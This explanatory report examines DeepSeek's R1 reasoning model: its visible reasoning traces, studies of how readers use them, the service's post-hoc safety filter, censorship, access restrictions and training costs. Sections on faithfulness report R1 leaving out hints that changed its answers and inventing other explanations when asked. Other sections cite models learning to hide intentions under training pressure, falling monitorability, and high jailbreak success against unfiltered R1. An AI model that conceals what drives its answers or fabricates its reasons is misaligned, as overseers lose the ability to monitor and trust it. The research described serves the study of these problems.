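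These accusations make it more likely that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs at some point, and they cover the months when it was developing R1. But they concern several companies over about two years, and DeepSeek could have distilled American models for another purpose and still have trained R1's reasoning by the method it published. Only DeepSeek's unpublished data or OpenAI's usage records could show whether R1's general training included any OpenAI answers beyond those the crawler picked up.

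## What changed when users could read the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it showed ChatGPT users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Developers using the API saw none of it, although OpenAI charged them for every reasoning token and suggested leaving room for about 25,000.

Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quoted OpenAI's release-day explanation for hiding o1's reasoning from users. OpenAI thought it might later want to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating the user. This required letting the model write freely, without training its reasoning to follow company policy or suit users' taste. As a result, the reasoning might contain things OpenAI did not want to show the public. The company also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean stopping rivals from training on the text.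 Willison, who builds software on these models, called the decision a big step backwards because customers could not see how the model had handled a complicated prompt.

DeepSeek either did not share these worries or did not act on them. R1 users, like R1-Lite-Preview users before them, could read the whole trace as the model wrote it.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) reproduced a short trace for a school arithmetic problem, which asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs two bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 restated the problem and wrote that it was not very confident with this kind of thing. It halved two, added the result to the blue fibre and got three about halfway through the trace. It then wrote "Wait" and checked that "that much" referred to the blue fibre. It reread the question and considered whether the white fibre could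 be half of something else, then whether it could be half of the total. It rejected that last reading because of the question's wording, and only then wrote that it was confident. The answer below the trace gave the same sum in three numbered lines, with no sign of doubt.

### Trust and understanding among users

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1*, written within weeks of the release, reported that early users often noticed hesitation throughout the trace, even when the final answer sounded overconfident. They found the visible hesitation more honest and trusted the model more because of it. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quoted a similar remark by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. Brown recalled that people whom OpenAI briefed before o1-preview's release usually grasped its importance when they saw the reasoning live. These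 are anecdotes, mostly about enthusiasts or insiders.

In experiments, ordinary readers liked R1's traces much less. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) recruited 100 people in four groups and showed everyone the same five questions and answers about the timing of events. One group read R1's traces. The others read summaries of the traces, explanations that a model wrote afterwards, or short derivations that a program generated. R1's traces came last on every measure of clarity. Asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, readers gave the traces 3.46 out of 5 and the summaries 4.54. Frustration was 4.58 with the traces and 2.04 with the summaries.

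A tiring text can still help a reader catch a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with R1's answers to problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve such problems themselves, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, earning 25 cents for every correct judgement.

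| Shown with R1's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people with R1's full reasoning trace accepted many more of the right answers and almost exactly as many of the wrong ones, so their judgement improved somewhat. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each group had only 25 people, or about 100 judgements per acceptance rate, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. Still, people who saw the full trace accepted more than half of R1's wrong answers.

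Another part of the same study gives better support to the worry about persuasion. Only half of all the answers in the study were right, but participants accepted 87% of answers when they rated the trace as helpful, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were correct 67% of the time. However, participants may have rated a trace as helpful because they already believed the answer.

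In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to read reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, presented in six formats. Some of the reasoning contained planted errors. The participants preferred reasoning that followed an explicit plan or split the problem into parts, but they found the errors more reliably in plain step-by-step text. The examples averaged about four steps, so the result may not carry over to R1, whose reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

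A display of "thinking" can also improve people's opinion of a chatbot without explaining anything. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a bad habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. In some versions, a sentence about the chatbot's good intentions appeared for five seconds before the reply. People described the version without this sentence as less warm and less engaging, even though the researchers generated the advice with the same instructions in every version.

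### What researchers found in the traces

Because R1's reasoning was visible, Marjanović and colleagues could analyse 400 traces from four kinds of task, using GPT-4o to label the parts and checking its labels themselves. They found that R1 consistently restates the problem, works through it once to a provisional answer, reconsiders that answer one or more times and then gives a final one. The restatement and the final decision are about the same length in every kind of task. Traces vary in length mainly because R1 reconsiders more in some than in others.

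Some of this reconsidering tries a new approach, but much of it repeats earlier reasoning, which Marjanović and colleagues called rumination. In one problem, eight people sit at a round table and three insist on sitting together. R1 treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. It then tried fixing one person's seat and got 240, compared the two results repeatedly, and by its twentieth cycle had produced a third answer, 480. R1 ruminated more on harder mathematics problems, where it repeated more of its own five-word sequences.

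DeepSeek had promoted R1-Lite-Preview with the slogan "Longer Reasoning, Better Performance". According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the preview's AIME score rose from 21% with under 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 did best on each problem within a certain range of lengths, and that accuracy was substantially lower in longer traces. The two findings are compatible because a model needs enough tokens to finish hard problems, but when it writes far more than usual on a given problem, its reasoning has often gone wrong. The extra length may be more a symptom of failure than a cause. R1 also could not reliably keep to a length the user asked for, although cutting it off at a fixed limit saved a lot of computation with little loss of accuracy.

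On moral and cultural questions, R1's reasoning traces were longer in English than in Chinese, and its answers reflected different values in the two languages.

### Whether a trace reports what led to the answer

The reasoning R1 shows may not be what determines its answer. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reports the factors that led to the answer. A model could take an answer from a hint in the question and then write a sensible derivation of it. That derivation would be unfaithful even if it were correct.

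Nobody can yet read the full cause of an answer from a model's weights, so researchers introduce a known influence and check whether it appears in the model's reasoning. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 with R1 and their own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) described the experiment and repeated it on a larger scale. The model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the hint makes it switch to that option, a judge checks the reasoning trace for an acknowledgment of the hint.

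Anthropic used six kinds of hint:

- an expert's opinion;
- a claim that the model had chosen this option before;
- a visual pattern;
- an answer in the question's metadata;
- a clue to how the grading worked;
- an answer that someone had supposedly obtained without permission.

When a hint changed the model's answer, R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. Reasoning traces that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did.

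R1 still acknowledged the influence of hints far more often than ordinary models did. Within weeks of its release, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar test, in which the trace had to describe the hint's effect and not just repeat the hint. When a Stanford professor's supposed opinion changed the answer, R1 described that effect 59% of the time, compared with 7% for V3. R1's rate was lower with other hints.

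| Test | Hint | How often R1 acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | Long argument for one option | 34% |
| Chua and Evans | Black square beside the right option in earlier examples | 25% |
| Chua and Evans | Answer inserted as if R1 had given it | 6% |
| Chua and Evans | User asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% |
| Anthropic, according to Young | Six kinds combined | 39% |
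| Young | Five of the six kinds combined (no visual pattern) | 74.8% |

R1's training may explain its advantage over V3. Developers usually train chat models with reward models that score the reasoning along with the answer. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o act as a reward model, it gave higher scores to traces that didn't mention the hint. DeepSeek rewarded R1's reasoning mainly for reaching the right result, so training put less pressure on the reasoning to look tidy. Chua and Evans acknowledged that this evidence is indirect.

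Young's much higher figure comes from a test of 12 open-weights models on 498 questions. Young offered three explanations for the gap: the hints were more explicit, the judge accepted looser acknowledgements, and the company hosting R1 may have been running an updated version. The last seems likely, because without hints Young's R1 scored 81.5% on GPQA Diamond, ten points above the score DeepSeek had published in January 2025. The judging method also affects the result. A second method, which looked for keywords first, gave 94.8% for R1. These tests can't establish a single rate of faithfulness for R1, but they do show that it sometimes leaves out what changed its answer. It may also be selective about what it leaves out. In a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, cited by Young, R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones.

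Reading the trace was still better than reading only the answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found that R1 mentioned the hint in 95.5% of its traces and 72.5% of its final answers. Across all 12 models, the averages were about 87.5% for traces and 28.6% for final answers.

R1's open weights allowed a more direct experiment, because anyone running the model can write words into its trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked R1 for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. R1 included the expected item, such as Einstein, 99.7% of the time. The researchers then inserted a thought telling the model to leave that item out. R1 still included it 43.6% of the time when the thought gave a plausible reason, and 26.4% of the time when it gave an absurd one about hating humans. The trace therefore helps produce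 the answer. But when they asked R1 why the item was missing, it gave the inserted reason in only 35.3% of the plausible cases and 5.1% of the absurd ones. It usually made up another explanation, so asking R1 to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the trace.

A correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models trained on school mathematics problems for which a program could check the reasoning exactly. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. Even models trained on traces from unrelated problems correctly solved 82% of problems of familiar kinds. R1 may behave differently from these specially trained models, but the results are a reason not to treat a trace as a proof.

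### Should the public see raw reasoning?

R1's traces probably helped people understand the technology in one respect. Users could see that R1 reached its answers by producing a long text with false starts, and they could often see where it had misread a question. o1's users could learn less from the summaries they were shown. The experiments on readers measured clarity, trust and the ability to judge answers, but not whether people better understood how language models work.

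The traces could also mislead people about how uncertain the model was. R1's hesitant first-person voice, which early users found honest, was partly a style that DeepSeek had chosen because users liked it. Marjanović and colleagues noted that R1 kept re-examining points just after expressing confidence in them.

Harmful content is a harder problem. A trace can contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out, and R1 scored lower on safety when testers counted the trace. *Reasoning Revealed* had already warned that visible steps might make the preview easier to manipulate. A developer can train a model to keep its reasoning free of harmful content, but OpenAI reported in March 2025 that strong training pressure on the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions and still misbehave. DeepSeek had applied some of this pressure, since its harmlessness reward covered R1's reasoning.

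Summaries avoid that conflict, because the developer can leave the raw text alone and clean up only what it displays. But outsiders then can't check the raw text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and answers alone. The case for raw traces is therefore strongest for researchers and independent testers. The measured benefit is small for an ordinary user who wants to know whether an answer is right.

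### Rivals and OpenAI's change of February 2025

Rival developers could use the traces as training material. Bhambri and colleagues trained four small Llama and Qwen models on the kinds of text they had shown to readers. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, although readers had found them the hardest to follow. A developer that publishes only summaries therefore keeps the most useful training text from its rivals while giving users a version they find easier to read.

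OpenAI released its next small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1. At first OpenAI hid the model's reasoning tokens, while those of R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview were available, as *Reasoning in High Gear* pointed out. On 6 February, OpenAI began showing free and paying users a more detailed account of o3-mini's reasoning. Brown wrote that day that this was not the raw reasoning but "a big step closer".

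TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* includes OpenAI's description of the new display. The model first reasoned freely, then went back over the raw text to remove unsafe content and simplify complicated ideas. It could also translate the result into the user's language. OpenAI said it kept the raw version hidden because it was hard to understand. Some users complained, correctly, that they were still getting a summary, but TechRadar's writer found it much more informative than the old one.

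R1 very probably prompted this change, or at least brought it forward. In its statement to TechRadar, OpenAI instead cited feedback from users that seeing the reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers. But Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, and TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) both connected the change with R1, and the timing supports them. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all shown reasoning in 2024 without any such response from OpenAI, but by February 2025 DeepSeek's app had shown full traces to millions of people. The two explanations are also compatible, since users who had seen R1's traces had a new reason to ask OpenAI for the same.

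### What developers show now

The leading American developers did not move from summaries to full traces. OpenAI says it does not expose raw reasoning tokens, but developers can request a summary. Developers can read the full reasoning of its open-weights gpt-oss models, however, as a user confirmed in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Palod and colleagues list Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that show users what appear to be summaries.

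Anthropic showed users less of its models' reasoning over time. Its API returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only summaries for the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic said the summaries kept the benefits of the reasoning while "preventing misuse". For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic leaves the reasoning out of API responses by default, and developers have to ask for a summary.

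Anthropic's main concern about misuse here is distillation, in which others train models on Claude's reasoning without permission. To prevent this, Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and has restricted editing of earlier turns in a conversation, because people could use such edits to make Claude print its reasoning. It argues that a model trained on this text can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. This is similar to the "competitive advantage" reason OpenAI gave in 2024, with an added argument about safety.

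Raw reasoning may also be getting less informative to the developers who can still read it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. DeepSeek can't withdraw R1's traces as Anthropic withdrew Claude's, because anyone who runs the published weights gets the reasoning as ordinary output.

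## What could be filtered, blocked or withdrawn after release

From 20 January 2025, people could use R1 on DeepSeek's own service or run a downloaded copy, either on their own hardware or through another company that hosted it. The weights were the same in each case, but DeepSeek's service also had a filter that was not included in the download.

### The filter on DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek described the filter in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. After each exchange, a program compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often come up in conversations about safety and ethics. If one matches, the system sends the question and R1's answer to V3, DeepSeek's general model, along with 11 safety standards. V3 checks the answer against the standards and lists the numbers of any that the answer breaks. The system then decides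 whether to retract the answer.

Many of the standards resemble other companies' rules, such as bans on encouraging self-harm or helping with weapons, drugs, hacking and fraud. Others are broader and require answers to comply with local policies and laws, or forbid advice on getting around network restrictions. One rules out alarming predictions, such as an earthquake or a stock market crash within the next six months.

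The keyword step saves computation because V3 only has to review conversations that match the list. But a harmful exchange goes unreviewed if the question contains none of the listed words. The review also comes after the answer, so a user may already have read a response before the system retracts it.

A downloaded copy of R1 has neither step unless the person running it adds them. DeepSeek recommended that developers who offer R1 to the public add both, and it published the full instructions it gives to V3, whose weights are also public. This helps companies that want a safe product, but it doesn't prevent an operator from running R1 without a filter.

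### R1's safety scores with and without the filter

DeepSeek tested R1 on six public safety benchmarks. The filter's effect is clearest on HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. A higher score means a larger share of safe responses, and DeepSeek counted every refusal by the filter as safe.

| Model and text scored | HarmBench, with filter | HarmBench, without | Average of six, with filter | Average of six, without |
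|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, trace and answer | 89.3 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| R1, answer only | 96.3 | 58.0 | 96.0 | 89.7 |
| V3 | 96.0 | 67.0 | 96.3 | 91.5 |

The averages understate the filter's importance. DeepSeek reported a separate unfiltered score only for HarmBench and used the same figures for the other five benchmarks in both averages. The drop from 95.0 to 85.9 is therefore the HarmBench drop of 54.3 points divided by six, and does not measure the filter's effect on the other five.

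Without the filter, R1 also scored 23 points higher when DeepSeek hid the reasoning trace and graded only the answer.

DeepSeek attributed R1's low HarmBench score to poor performance on questions about intellectual property. It gave the example of a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 failed to refuse. It wrote that R1 performed consistently well on questions about other kinds of harm.

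Four of the other five scores offer some independent support for this, since DeepSeek took them from HELM, an evaluation platform at Stanford. They cover social bias, needless refusals, and requests about subjects such as self-harm, scams and violence. R1 scored between 95.3 and 97.5 on each, within about two points of OpenAI's o1. R1 evidently handled many plainly harmful questions well.

But lyrics are unlikely to explain most of the HarmBench result, which comes from DeepSeek's own testing. A score of 35.0 means that 65% of the responses were unsafe, and copyright is only one of the four areas the benchmark covers. The filter also removed more than four-fifths of R1's failures, even though none of its standards mentions copyright. The standard on local laws could be read broadly enough to include it. If lyrics had caused most of those failures, a keyword list built from safety and ethics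 terms would have had to catch a great many requests for song lyrics.

DeepSeek's own further tests also count against the explanation. The company wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of people more than 95% of the time on a sample. Intellectual property was a small part of this set. DeepSeek then repeated the test with wording designed to get past a model's safety training (jailbreaking). The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

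| Questions | V3 without filter | R1 without filter | R1 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20.3% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| Illegal activity | 17.3% | 28.9% | 6.6% |
| Harm to people | 17.5% | 32.5% | 13.0% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 16.9% | 6.9% |
| All questions | 17.6% | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| All questions, with jailbreaking | 36.4% | 85.9% | 4.3% |

DeepSeek concluded that R1 performed "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour, which is true of the service with its filter. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers in that category more often than any other model DeepSeek tested, including GPT-4o (22.5%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (14.1%).

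The last row matters most for the open weights. DeepSeek said open models are vulnerable to jailbreaking because local copies lack a filter. This can only be part of the explanation, because V3 had no filter in the same test and gave unsafe answers less than half as often as R1. The two models share a base, so something in R1's later training must have made it easier to manipulate, though DeepSeek's tests don't identify what.

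The filter also made R1 refuse more often. On ordinary questions from the set, it raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%, and under jailbreaking the filtered service refused 87.3% of the time. DeepSeek preferred an answer that engages with the question and warns about the risks to a refusal. In a version of the test in 50 languages, it gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. R1 got 85.9% of the possible points with the filter and 74.2% without it, and DeepSeek called the safety of the model without the filter "moderate".

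These tests counted answers that GPT-4o classified as unsafe, not actual harm. An answer classified as unsafe may be wrong, or no more useful than a web search. Open models with weak safeguards, including V3, also existed before R1. R1 had stronger reasoning than those models and, without the filter, gave unsafe answers to most jailbreak prompts.

### What DeepSeek had disclosed by release day

People who downloaded R1 in January 2025 had almost none of this information. The paper that came with the weights mentioned the harmlessness reward and reported that R1 did worse than V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, mainly because safety training had taught it to refuse some of the questions. The paper gave no safety benchmark results and didn't describe the filter.

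DeepSeek published its safety report and its advice to add a filter in September 2025, almost eight months after the release. It can't have had the published comparison ready at release, because it copied HELM's scores from the website in April 2025 and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February. DeepSeek may well have run earlier tests in private, but companies that began offering R1 to their customers in the first weeks had to find out for themselves how it behaved without DeepSeek's filter.

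### Political censorship in the service and in the weights

Ordinary users noticed the filter's political censorship most. When they asked DeepSeek's service about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or the persecution of Uyghurs, R1 sometimes began a substantive answer before the filter replaced it with the message "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

An answer that appears and then disappears is consistent with a system that reviews text after the model has written it. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the filter in its safety report deleted these answers, but the requirement to follow local policies would cover the deletions. Chinese rules require chatbots to follow the government's line on such subjects.

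People who ran R1 themselves did not have this software layer, but even local copies sometimes gave answers that matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When NBC News asked about Taiwan, R1 described the island as "an inalienable part of China's territory". These tendencies come from training and are stored in the weights, so running the model without the layer does not remove them.

The owner of a copy of the model can train it further, and users reported that they had removed the refusals this way. The slant was harder to remove. Versions modified to answer freely still leaned towards the Chinese government's view of Taiwan and of Xi Jinping's human rights record. This is probably because a refusal is a fairly uniform behaviour that further training can target, whereas a slant affects the choice of facts and wording in many answers.

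Further training can also remove the safeguards that most people would want to keep. A user who can train R1 to discuss Tiananmen can also train it to discuss weapons, and DeepSeek could not have published weights that allowed only the first.

### Attempts to limit access

Companies and governments began trying to restrict DeepSeek within a week of R1's release. Most of their measures concerned the app or DeepSeek's handling of data.

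| Date | Measure | What it reached | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek limits registration | New accounts on the hosted service | Temporary |
| 29 January 2025 | DeepSeek closes an exposed database | Its own servers | Permanent, but no help with data already copied |
| 30 January 2025 | Italy orders a block | The hosted chatbot | Existing users soon reported that they still had access |
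| February 2025 | South Korea suspends new downloads | The app in Korean stores | About two months |
| July 2026 | The US Department of Homeland Security orders removal | The company, its models and products built on them, in civilian agencies | Still in force when the department disclosed it in October 2026 |

DeepSeek imposed the registration limit itself, after what it called a large-scale attack on its servers. It restricted which phone numbers people could use to register but still accepted email addresses and Google accounts. Most people abroad could still sign up, and the app went on to have its busiest days yet. The limit did not affect the use of weights that people had already downloaded.

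Two days later, researchers at the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million entries, including users' chat messages, API keys and internal logs going back to 6 January, and an intruder could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek secured it within an hour of hearing from Wiz, but nobody could be sure who, if anyone, had copied the conversations before Wiz found them. A hosted service has the advantage that one company can fix a fault for everybody at once. But the leak was possible only because DeepSeek had gathered its users' conversations in one place, whereas R1 running on a private machine sends no conversations to DeepSeek.

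Privacy was also regulators' main concern. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January what it did with personal data, found the response inadequate and ordered the block two days later. Italians who had already installed the app reported that it still worked, and the website did too. In June, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had adequately warned users about false information, which suggests that the service was still available in the country.

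South Korea's regulator confirmed in February that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and suspended new downloads until the company complied with Korean privacy law. DeepSeek's local representative admitted shortcomings. In April the regulator announced that DeepSeek had transferred the personal information of more than a million South Koreans to China without their consent, and downloads resumed late that month. Of all these measures, the suspension came closest to achieving its aim. The regulator wanted one specific change, in how DeepSeek treated data, and the company had a reason to cooperate because it wanted its app back in the stores.

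American restrictions applied to government equipment. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) described a state executive order that barred state employees from using DeepSeek's AI on official devices, contractors from using it on state equipment, and everyone from using it over the state's wireless networks. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed similar bans that also covered other Chinese models. A state can enforce such rules because it owns the devices and networks, but the rules don't apply to a resident's home computer.

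The federal order of 2026 went further. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued it on 24 July but only made it public in October, as Nagle (2026) reported in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but it exempts national security systems and lets agencies ask for exceptions.

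Unlike the earlier measures, the order covers other companies' products, so it applies to the weights even after they have left DeepSeek. Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the order leaves unclear how it treats DeepSeek models that others have trained further, or models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. They gave the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which have long relied on DeepSeek's models in training. A strict reading could exclude an American company's product because DeepSeek's models were used to train it. An agency would struggle to check this, since developers need not disclose what they trained on.

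Even on the strictest reading, the order controls only what federal agencies use. Private businesses and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek, according to the Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order came eighteen months after R1's release, when DeepSeek had already replaced the model with newer ones.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

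A copy of R1's weight files works as well as the original and runs without DeepSeek's permission, an account or a connection to its servers. DeepSeek therefore cannot switch off a copy and has no complete record of who has one. It could remove the files from its own download page, but the MIT licence permits others to keep sharing theirs. It could also publish a safer version under stricter terms, but nobody would have to adopt it, and people who want to misuse the model would have the least reason to switch.

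Full-size R1 is too big for a home computer, so many people use it through companies that host it. A government could still order those companies to filter the model or drop it, and download sites could remove the files. These steps would put off casual users, but they wouldn't stop an organisation with its own servers or people running the six smaller models on their own machines.

DeepSeek could have kept more options open by releasing R1 in stages. It could have first offered R1 only on its own servers, as it had just done with R1-Lite-Preview, then watched for misuse and let outsiders test the model before deciding whether to release the weights. It could also have published the smaller models first. At the least, it could have published the safety results and the filter's instructions on the same day as the weights. If testers had found a serious problem during a hosted stage, DeepSeek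 could have retrained or withdrawn the model before anyone downloaded the weights, which it could not recall after 20 January.

Staged access would have had significant drawbacks. Users would have had to send their questions to servers in China, where the database leak showed they could be exposed, and accept the censored version. Researchers could not have inserted thoughts into R1's reasoning to see how its answers changed, or tested the model without its filter. Restricting the weights to approved researchers is also unreliable. Meta tried it with its first Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files on the internet.

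The argument for a staged release depends on how likely testers are to find something serious enough to stop it. Testers would almost certainly have found R1's weakness to jailbreaking, since DeepSeek later found it in its own tests. It is less clear whether that would have justified withholding the weights, given that other open models were already available. A few weeks' delay would still have been a small setback for DeepSeek compared with a mistake it could not correct.

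### China's proposed export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published draft rules that would apply before a model leaves the country, adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Ifeng, said these included training methods for large models, agent systems and computing clusters. The rules would also apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad.

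Regulators in Italy and South Korea acted against the hosted service and left the weights alone, because they wanted to protect their residents' data, which flows through the service. China's draft does almost the opposite. It exempts access through apps, websites and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and concentrates on the transfer of the technology itself. The Chinese ministries want to keep control of technology that they consider important to national security, and a company doesn't hand that over by selling access to a hosted model. The commerce ministry also mentioned misuse, including AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

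Open releases would get easier treatment than other transfers. AsiaOne described the procedure as simplified licensing, while ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called it automatic. If approval is automatic, the rule would not have delayed R1 by much. It would still give the government a record of what companies intend to publish and a procedure it could tighten later. Brand and Lambert thought the first reactions to the draft were overblown, but reported that many observers took it seriously for this reason. Others they trusted suspected that the real target was the sale of Chinese AI start-ups to foreign buyers.

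Companies had to start registering some transfers on the day the draft rules appeared. Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had finished the process. People abroad had already been using both companies' models for a long time, though AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the registration as state approval for global use, which could suggest that the companies had previously lacked permission. According to Ifeng, MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some unreleased ones, for both open publication and licensing to foreign customers.

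A stricter policy is possible. AsiaOne cited an earlier Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. The draft does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and R1 had been public in both forms for 21 months.

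## The training-cost figures and the stock-market fall of 27 January

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, lost more market value than any company had ever lost in a day. A month earlier, DeepSeek had published a training cost of about $6 million for V3, the general model that shares R1's base. Accounts of the fall often gave this figure as R1's training cost. R1's additional training cost about $294,000, but DeepSeek disclosed this only in September 2025, so investors did not know it in January.

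### Where the two figures come from

DeepSeek estimated its training cost by counting GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and assuming that a chip cost $2 an hour to rent. The chip was Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 designed with slower connections between chips to comply with US export controls on China.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the arithmetic for V3. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, for a total of 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Training the model to handle longer texts and follow instructions took another 124,000 GPU-hours.

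According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. It used a further 5,000 GPU-hours to generate examples.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | December 2024 |
| V3, longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | December 2024 |
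| V3, later training | 5,000 | $10,000 | December 2024 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** | |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | September 2025 |
| Examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 | September 2025 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | September 2025 |
| **R1, total added** | **147,000** | **$294,000** | |

The two totals come to $5.87 million, of which R1's training is 5%. Other developers could skip the remaining 95% by downloading V3's weights.

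### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that the $5.576 million covered only the official training run. It excluded earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excluded salaries, other running costs and the cost of an early R1-series model, whose reasoning DeepSeek used to train V3. The R1 figure excluded preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

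The most misleading omission from the $5.6 million figure is the purchase price of the hardware. The figure uses a rental price, which covers a small share of a chip's cost for each hour of use. But DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, which had to be bought first, so $6 million would not have been enough to start an AI laboratory and produce R1. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent fund, had reportedly spent many times $5.6 million on computing equipment by 2021.

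The figures are still believable for what they cover. Epoch AI checked V3's figure by multiplying the model's 37 billion active parameters by its 14.8 trillion training tokens and by six, the usual number of operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, DeepSeek's chips could have done that in under a quarter of the reported time, so Epoch AI thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price per hour.

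DeepSeek did not disclose R1's training cost in January, so Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million. The estimate was more than three times the true cost, but this was surprisingly close given that Epoch AI assumed 128 times too many answers per training step. It probably offset most of that error by also assuming that the chips would work about as efficiently as they had on V3, since the true figures imply that each answer cost far more than it expected.

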